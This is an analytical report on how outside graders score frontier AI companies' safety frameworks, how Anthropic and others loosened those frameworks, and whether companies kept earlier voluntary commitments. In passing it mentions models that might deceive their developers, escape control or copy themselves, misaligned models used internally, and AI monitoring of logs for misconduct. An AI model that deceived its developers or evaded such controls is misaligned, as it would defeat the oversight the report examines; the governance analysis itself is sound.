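For each criterion, a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero means the company does not mention the subject, 25 that it gives limited information, and 100 that it meets the highest possible standard. A firm commitment such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers each scored some of the criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can see the reasoning behind any score they dispute.

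Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These scores apply to frameworks from before 2026, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP. SaferAI had already released ratings on the same 65 criteria in July 2025, and Semafor covered them in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The July ratings and the December study both come from SaferAI, so they should not count as two independent assessments. SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, are not comparable with either because SaferAI then also gave credit for research papers and reports on individual models.

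The Future of Life Institute bases its grades on expert judgement. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks, and send companies a survey. Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey. Seven academics and governance experts then grade each company from A+ to F in the areas that match their expertise. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades. It publishes the experts' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed.

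In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

The lower framework grades are hard to interpret because a company can receive a D- without having a framework. xAI, which has one, received a D. Z.ai and Alibaba have none but received a D- because the reviewers gave some credit for signing general commitments and having dedicated safety teams. Mistral also has no framework and has signed a commitment, but it received an F.

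### The weakest parts of the frameworks

The three graders agree most clearly about thresholds. The Midas Project found them vague, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found them rarely numerical, and in SaferAI's study every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

Companies can give numbers and still get that last result, because SaferAI wants to know both how bad an outcome would be and how likely the company will allow it to become. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but this definition doesn't cover likelihood. Similarly, an airline regulator would learn little from a manufacturer that defined a crash precisely but didn't say how many crashes per million flights it would tolerate.

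Meta's 2026 framework uses scores on a set of cybersecurity challenges to help decide whether a model is high-risk. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta discloses no such figures and says only that it will use a mix of automated tests, adversarial testing and human studies. An outsider could therefore in principle check Meta's decision on cyber risk, but not its decision on chemical and biological risk.

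SaferAI found other parts even less developed. Almost no company had a process for discovering dangers that were not already on its list, and every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on this. A company that tests carefully whether its models could help with pathogens and cyberattacks could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to include. For models that might escape their developers' control, SaferAI wanted safeguards that companies could apply, but the companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

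Oversight inside the companies was also weak. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75 per cent, and no other company scored above 25 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also complained that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' approval.

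Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational and say that these low scores may be natural in such a young field. Aviation developed its safety rules by investigating crashes over decades, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that way.

This is a fair excuse for only some of the gaps. SaferAI calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion, and called this the "peer ceiling". For risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39 per cent, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do it well. For governance, the ceiling is 75 per cent, but the median score is 20 per cent. Appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no scientific advance, and at least one competitor has usually promised something similar.

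In Seoul the companies promised thresholds that someone could check, so they cannot blame the standard for all of the vagueness. A company whose threshold depends on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", but which gives no way to measure them, has fallen short of its own pledge as well as SaferAI's ideal.

### Whether the graders agree

A further comparison comes from AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which scored what companies did about extreme risks more broadly. Its categories included testing for dangerous abilities, preventing misuse, preparing for very strong security, and sharing information about risk. Five companies appear in its scores, SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's index:

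| Company | SaferAI, framework text (2025) | Future of Life Institute, frameworks (2026) | Future of Life Institute, overall (2026) | AI Lab Watch, wider practice (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | 3% |

The graders mostly agree on which companies are ahead, and all of them rank Anthropic first and xAI last. The five companies form ten pairs. SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's framework grades put nine of those pairs in the same order, differing only on Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch agree on eight.

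The graders' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share material. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators for its section on frameworks and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though the Institute's own panel does the grading. The Institute also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. If SaferAI overlooked a promise in one of the frameworks, the panel might miss it too.

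Small gaps between companies mean little. If SaferAI's 65 criteria all counted equally, raising one score from 25 to 50 per cent would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, and three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. This is a rough estimate because the real weights vary, but SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about where one level ends and the next begins. It ranks Meta above Google DeepMind by one point. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta sets out threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases that leave it free to decide later.

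The graders also disagree about how good the best framework is. A B- is worth 2.7 points out of 4.3, or about 63 per cent, while SaferAI gave Anthropic 34 per cent. Part of the difference may come from grading different versions of Anthropic's policy, but most of it probably comes from the graders' different standards. University teachers give a B- to decent work with faults, while SaferAI reserves high marks for something like the safety documentation of a nuclear plant. A funder could therefore describe the same company as fairly good or as failing, depending on which grader it quoted.

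Changes between editions are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's framework grade from the Future of Life Institute rose from a C+ in the winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* to a B- in the summer 2026 edition, even though the company had dropped its general pause commitment in between. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's main recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse it. The higher grade may reflect other features of the new policy that reviewers liked, such as outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or the addition of a member to the panel. A funder that watched only the grade would have missed the change that many advocates cared about most.

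### Words or deeds

SaferAI scores only the text of a company's framework. It gives no credit for good practices the framework leaves out and deducts nothing for broken promises. Stelling and colleagues point this out, and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the model report its framework had led people to expect. The Midas Project's tracker also deals mainly with wording.

xAI's scores show how much this matters. On the text of its framework, it earned nearly half as much as Anthropic. On risk analysis alone, the two were level at 21 per cent. But on AI Lab Watch's measure of wider practice, xAI earned one ninth of Anthropic's score, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. A reader who had only SaferAI's table would think the two companies much closer than they are.

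The Future of Life Institute tries to assess companies' conduct. Its section on risk assessment covers tests that companies have carried out, not those they have only promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in that section, although their frameworks received a B-, a C+ and a C respectively. Among these three leaders, a better framework did not go with better testing. Meta and xAI, which rank lower, have weaker frameworks than the leaders and also test less.

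Even this evidence comes largely from the companies. The institute says it cannot independently verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, it describes Anthropic as having put most of its framework into operation because Anthropic said so in the survey. The institute also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

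None of the graders can therefore show that a framework has made a model less dangerous. They can show which companies have made clear promises and, in some cases, which have published some evidence of keeping them. SaferAI assesses the content of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's index also partly assesses whether companies follow them, but much of its evidence comes from the companies themselves.

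### The graders' own interests

The Future of Life Institute is an advocate as well as a grader. It organised the 2023 pause letter, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Low grades help the case for regulation, so the institute has a reason to welcome them.

The institute has taken some precautions. The panel members are volunteers, and the institute says it chose them partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, though that seems to mean only that they have no ties to the companies. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and others have long warned publicly about AI's dangers. A panel with these views might mark every company down, but it has less obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Google DeepMind, so the ranking deserves more trust than the grades themselves.

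SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, then gave that framework 24 per cent, the third-highest score of the twelve and ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. G42's governance score was second only to Anthropic's. This need not involve favouritism, since an organisation will naturally help a client include what it looks for in a framework. But the score is better evidence that G42 wrote to SaferAI's criteria than that it handles risk better than Google does.

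### Raising a score without becoming safer

SaferAI's figures suggest that a company with the median score of 18 per cent would reach 54 per cent, 20 points more than Anthropic, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. Stelling and colleagues present this as evidence that higher standards are achievable. It is also evidence that a company could get the highest score in the industry by redrafting its framework, without changing anything about its models.

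The company would probably be safer if it then did everything in its new framework, but SaferAI would give it the same score if it didn't. The study gives two examples of how a company could earn marks without becoming safer. It can set capability thresholds so high that a dangerous model never reaches them, or promise an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacks the skill or independence to find problems.

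The Future of Life Institute's index also includes points that are easy to earn. Its section on information sharing has ten indicators, including whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it signed the Seoul commitments. Both are some evidence of a company's attitude, but signing takes little effort, as Mistral and Z.ai have shown.

A company can also do useful safety work and get no credit for it. In 2022, Anthropic described a broad search for unexpected dangers in its models, but SaferAI did not count it because the practice was missing from Anthropic's framework and might have ended. That was reasonable for a study of commitments, but it means a company gets more credit for writing down an old practice than for starting a new one and keeping quiet about it.

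California's law may discourage empty promises by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives a company a reason to promise only what it will do, but an equally good reason to replace "we will" with "we may". That change would lower its score with SaferAI even if its conduct stayed the same.

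## How have companies weakened their frameworks, and was that justified?

The largest AI developers have all changed their safety frameworks. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because it keeps every version of its RSP online and lists the changes at the end of the current one.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened or clarified |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Six months between full rounds of tests, up from three; no fixed tests; a wider escape clause | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards |
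| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | No general pause commitment; most stronger safeguards no longer a duty | Risk Reports, a Roadmap and some outside review |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | None | A clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
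| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | None | Outside trustees can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | None stated | A redrafted threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all regular staff | Public notice of redactions |

### The promises of 2023

In the first RSP, Anthropic made safeguards a condition of building more powerful models. It wrote, in a sentence PC Gamer quotes, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Another passage made the commitment explicit: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces that passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) because Evan Hubinger had once quoted it to a critic who thought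 the pause conditions were unclear.

Anthropic's 2023 policy was vaguest about the promises that would be hardest to keep. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, and Anthropic promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. According to Karnofsky in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people generally took these higher levels to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers.

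### Looser terms before the rewrite

In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic replaced its list of ASL-3 measures with a statement of what they should achieve. It also changed what would happen if a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Such a model would originally have triggered stricter safeguards, but now it would trigger only more testing, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it had in mind, did not call for ASL-3.

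Some of these changes were sensible. A fixed test becomes outdated when researchers find a better one, and Anthropic reported that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

The wider escape clause is harder to defend as a routine update. It let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if even one competitor was careless, rather than only when disaster was imminent, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk "would be small". Williams and Freund point out that the clause made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle, though Anthropic put it in a footnote.

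The change of 14 May 2025 was also to a footnote. ASL-3 security had not been required to protect against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the control of a capable foreign government. Anthropic extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the biological threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees who could steal it.

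The reason is plausible, but Karnofsky's account makes the timing look worse. He says staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed that even skilled technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard required less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower requirement even without its main new measure, limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic chose the easier reading days before the standard first applied. A funder that checked only whether the company had met ASL-3 would have recorded a success without noticing that Anthropic had just changed the requirement.

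### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Karnofsky started pushing for a rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy in February 2025, and the company issued it a year later. Anthropic dropped the wording that implied it would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable, and it no longer requires most of the stronger safeguards. The old policy set out protections for two levels beyond current abilities, while the new one covers only the next level. Security that could prevent state-backed thieves from stealing model weights, which RAND calls Security Level 4, now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with a reference to cyber operations, and did not explain why.

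Another loss attracted less attention. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty. Drafts of the rewrite had existed for months, so Anthropic did not invent it to escape this decision, but it dropped the duty at a time when it was struggling to show that the duty did not yet apply.

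Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had, and its promise of ASL-3 protections no longer depends on what rivals do. It also kept the role of Responsible Scaling Officer and the channel for staff to report violations anonymously.

The main addition was the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company thinks it is right to continue. A system card, which usually accompanies a new model, covers only that model. If Anthropic considers the industry's risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it has to compare itself with them and describe what it did to raise the alarm. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of the board, must then both approve the report.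 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, has a section near the beginning on how the RSP has changed since the previous report, which makes it harder to revise the policy quietly.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company, which both chose the goal and judged the result, met it on 6 October, almost three months early.

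Version 3.0 required Anthropic to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the company had redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer in such cases must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it sees an almost complete text and publishes its comments. Karnofsky concedes that the requirement should ideally apply earlier. Version 3.2 also requires Anthropic to arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

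Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic also reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The company once had to justify relaxing its safeguards, but now someone has to show that the conditions for tightening them apply. Anthropic warns that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether they do.

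### A threshold that would not stay still

Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026. Version 3.0 of its framework set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. That could mean either that AI improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, and version 3.1 specified the first meaning.

In version 3.4, Anthropic considered a harder case, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dry up, so the overall pace stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it wants the threshold to catch progress that feeds on itself. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

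By late 2026 the argument had narrowed to small numerical differences. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had.

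Karnofsky had written that crossing the equivalent line in the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. Under the current RSP, the company will instead research unusually strong security, log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for misconduct, test its models' behaviour systematically, and report on the results. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment less than nine months before the event that would have tested it.

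Anthropic may not have to get an outside review now unless the trustees ask for one. The automatic rule applies only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November, has done so.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risks its framework covered. In the 2023 version, the highest level of this risk was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would rely instead on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and monitoring of how people used its models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing and thought that persuasion needed a safeguard from the company as well as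 a response from society.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The document, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and Europe. It has a heading for harmful manipulation, probably because the European code of practice names manipulation among the risks that companies must assess.

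Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also relaxed its limits on release. Previously it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The change for "high" risk models is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A very capable model with strong safeguards could therefore already have qualified as "medium".

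The clause about rivals did loosen OpenAI's framework, but with conditions. OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. On paper, this is stricter than the escape clause in version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which didn't require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than its rival.

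OpenAI strengthened other parts of its framework. AI Lab Watch welcomed that the new version gave prominence to the danger of misaligned models being used inside the company, which the old version had covered in one sentence. However, it found the proposed safeguards worrying.

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. The second version, in February 2025, introduced recommended security levels and a section on models that might deceive their developers. The third, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a risk, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. But in the second version, Google DeepMind also described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. Anthropic moved closer to these conditional terms in its 2026 rewrite.

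Meta's 2025 framework built a comparison with rivals into its thresholds by reserving the highest level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta's model might not reach that level, and the company would not need an escape clause.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. This had not obviously happened at OpenAI by the summer. The company wrote in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and in August it halted some work under the 2025 text. It is less clear whether the versions that Google DeepMind and Meta issued in April are weaker overall than the ones they replaced. OpenAI's planned rewrite will be a better test, because it follows the first time the old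 terms seriously constrained the company.

### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense for the company to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, not a warning. Anthropic was still arguing against pausing alone in June 2026, when it said a pause would be meaningful only if several well-resourced developers agreed to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

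Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP, but OpenAI's later halts in August were partly a response to its framework. In November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to gain time for better safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also held back the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

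So a leading developer can apparently wait some weeks. That weakens the case for giving up every general promise to pause, but it doesn't address Karnofsky's larger worry. The old RSP seemed to demand security against the best-resourced governments, and RAND has described the highest level of such security as "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought that reaching the required level in time might mean stopping for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the November delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In the same essay, he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

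Anthropic also argues that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, it could not show whether the risk was low or high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also redrafted its AI research threshold repeatedly, which is further evidence that nobody knew how to set these thresholds in advance.

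The ambiguity argument supports changing the tests more than changing the consequences. A company that can't tell whether it has crossed a line can act as if it has, as Anthropic did when it switched on ASL-3. OpenAI took the same approach to Astra, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This precaution becomes unbearable when the safeguard is a halt that could last for years, so the ambiguity argument depends heavily on the argument about cost.

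Karnofsky's most original argument is that Anthropic's policy made it harder to assess risk honestly. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that he thought would badly damage the company and do little public good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted the people assessing risk to have less to fear from their own conclusions.

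The November declaration fits his account. Crossing the threshold did not require a pause, and Anthropic announced that it had done so, relying on forecasts it could easily have called premature. But the company may have had other motives, since it made the announcement in a filing to prospective shareholders, whom it has a legal duty to warn. Any rule with a penalty also gives people a reason to deny that they have triggered it, and the usual remedy is to let somebody else decide rather than to abolish the penalty. Anthropic has moved slightly towards this by giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but it still makes the final decision.

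Williams and Freund set out three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- Keep the pause commitment and obey it, which would mean falling behind and, in Anthropic's view, losing the ability to do its safety research.
- Keep the commitment but use the escape clause when the time came, which would give the company a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.
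- Drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last, although they first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and think it better to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise nobody will carry out.

The three courses leave out some intermediate options. Anthropic could have dropped the unreachable security standard but kept a promise to pause until it had safeguards it could build within months. It could also have published the Risk Reports and the Roadmap immediately and left the old commitment alone until it had to invoke the escape clause. Karnofsky considered something close to this and wrote that it would not obviously have been wrong, but he feared that two incompatible plans would confuse staff. Williams and Freund themselves suggest further promises Anthropic could have made alone, such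 as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

They also thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been lobbying much harder for regulation if only regulation could solve the problem. The company has since done more. In its October Roadmap, it planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports, and Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

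### The charge of a broken promise

Two of the sharpest critics object to what Anthropic gained while people believed the promise, but they don't think it should have kept the old text. Oliver Habryka calls that text "obviously unworkable" and says the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz thinks announcing the change openly was much better than quietly breaking the commitment later, and that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would.

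In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, said that Anthropic and its staff had presented the commitments as firmer than they were. He said they had also used them to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded much of this. He thought it likely that some critics had been dismissed in that way, and accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruitment. He rejected the point about regulation, because he thought the voluntary commitments were meant to show that such rules could work and so make laws more likely. But he wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more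 ironclad than they proved to be. He thought this showed "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those at fault.

Thomas also disclosed that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 as far back as January 2025. So for about thirteen months, the public was reading a policy that some people inside the company already expected to replace. During that time, SaferAI gave version 2.2 the highest score in the industry.

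Mowshowitz goes further and argues that a promise its maker can rewrite at will is not a commitment. When Anthropic's staff began calling the new Risk Reports a commitment too, Habryka objected and suggested they say the company was "intending" to publish them. Karnofsky answers that the RSP was never easy to change, and that the revision took a year of effort. He wants revisions to remain somewhat difficult, though less so than this one was. He would like people to judge each change on its merits and not assume that every loosening is dishonourable.

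But the friction came largely from the attitude Karnofsky complains about. No court could enforce the RSP, so the main deterrent to breaking it was that people would be angry. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky treats their anger as one more reason to stop making binding promises. If the public judged each revision only on its merits, as Karnofsky hopes, a company with a well-argued case could drop any promise with little backlash.

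His answer still has some merit. The promise lasted for 29 months, and by his account it pushed the company into work it would not otherwise have done. But it lasted only as long as the company could keep it without pausing. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to stop. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about zero.

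Chris Painter of METR, who had helped to frame the original idea, described another drawback. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment when anyone raised the alarm. If Anthropic called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then explained why it was carrying on, that would attract less attention than a company stopping work, as Williams and Freund also observe.

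On the evidence so far, Anthropic was justified in abandoning security targets it could not reach. Abandoning a general pause commitment along with them was less clearly justified, since events in late 2026 showed that shorter pauses were possible. The criticism of how Anthropic had presented the old policy is largely correct, and Karnofsky and Thomas have both conceded its main point.

### What a funder who counted the 2023 text should conclude

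If Karnofsky is right, a funder should never have assigned much value to the pause clause, because the benefit of the RSP was the pressure it put on staff to build safeguards, and that pressure survived the rewrite. The funder would keep most of its original score, expect more revisions, and judge Anthropic by whether it meets its Roadmap goals. It would also have to check that those goals were difficult, since Anthropic sets them itself.

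On Mowshowitz's reading, the funder should count the pause clause as a loss and then ask whether it did harm. Some people took jobs at Anthropic or softened their criticism because they believed the clause. If politicians also accepted a weaker law because of it, winning the clause may have done more harm than good. The funder should also give little credit for new commitments from any developer until one has kept a promise at real expense. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to count, but a longer delay in 2027 would be evidence against him.

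GovAI's analysis describes the rewrite as an exchange in which Anthropic gave up a promise it would probably have broken and took on reporting duties it can fulfil. Whether that was a good trade depends on how candidly Anthropic reports and whether other companies copy it, so a funder would lower its score for now and revisit it later. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the funder thought it was in 2023 that Anthropic would ever pause under the policy. A funder that put the chance at 5 per cent lost little, while one that put it at 50 per cent lost much of what it believed it had achieved.

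## Have companies kept the commitments that were in force?

A company breaks a commitment when it does something that the commitment's wording at the time ruled out. If it changes the wording first, it has rewritten the commitment rather than broken it. A funder who counts only breaches can miss rewrites that matter more. In 2024, Anthropic breached its policy by finishing a round of tests three days late, which was probably harmless. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to drop its general pause commitment, the promise many advocates cared about most.

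It can be unclear whether a company kept a commitment if, after its conduct is questioned, it says the wording always meant something narrower than readers assumed. OpenAI did this in February 2026, and whether it broke its framework depends on whether one accepts its explanation.

### What an outsider can check

To judge whether a company broke a commitment, an observer needs to know the wording in force at the time and what the company did. The wording is usually easy to find, but how easily an observer can find out what the company did depends on the kind of commitment.

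| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or safety report | Whether it exists, when it appeared and what it covers | Whether it is accurate and complete |
| Test a model before release | The results the company publishes | Whether the testers got the model to do its best, and what the company left out |
| Block dangerous uses of a released model | Whether the public product refuses, and how hard it is to trick | How the company deals with the users it catches |
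| Protect the model's weights | Very little, unless a theft becomes public | Nearly everything |
| Control models used inside the company | Very little, unless an incident becomes public | Nearly everything |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a company's security would help a thief. But outsiders therefore can't tell from a company's silence about the last two promises whether it has been careful or negligent.

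A few organisations see more because the companies give them access. OpenAI, for example, lets government testers in Britain and the United States try some models before release. The company still decides who gets access, to which version and for how long.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most systematic count of kept promises, though it covers commitments older than most safety frameworks. Fifteen companies made these eight voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The paper splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats.

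A company earned a point on a question if its own public documents showed that it had taken the relevant action, and zero if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest.

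The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. There were three criteria, and none of the other five companies met them all, so the average could not have exceeded about 21 per cent. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent. That low score is odd, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

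Scores on the individual questions are more informative than the totals. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also promotes the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-made images and sound, but companies without models that produce them got those points automatically.

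These scores all measure disclosure, so a company that guards its model weights well but tells nobody gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the others isn't evidence of a breach. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

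The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months before they were scored, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of a high score reflects what a company was doing before it was asked to commit.

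### Late and missing safety reports

The White House commitment on public reporting covered safety tests as well as models' abilities. It applied to new models more powerful than the industry's best at the time or, in the September 2023 version, than the company's own best. It set no deadline, but developers had usually published a report, called a model card or system card, when they released a major model.

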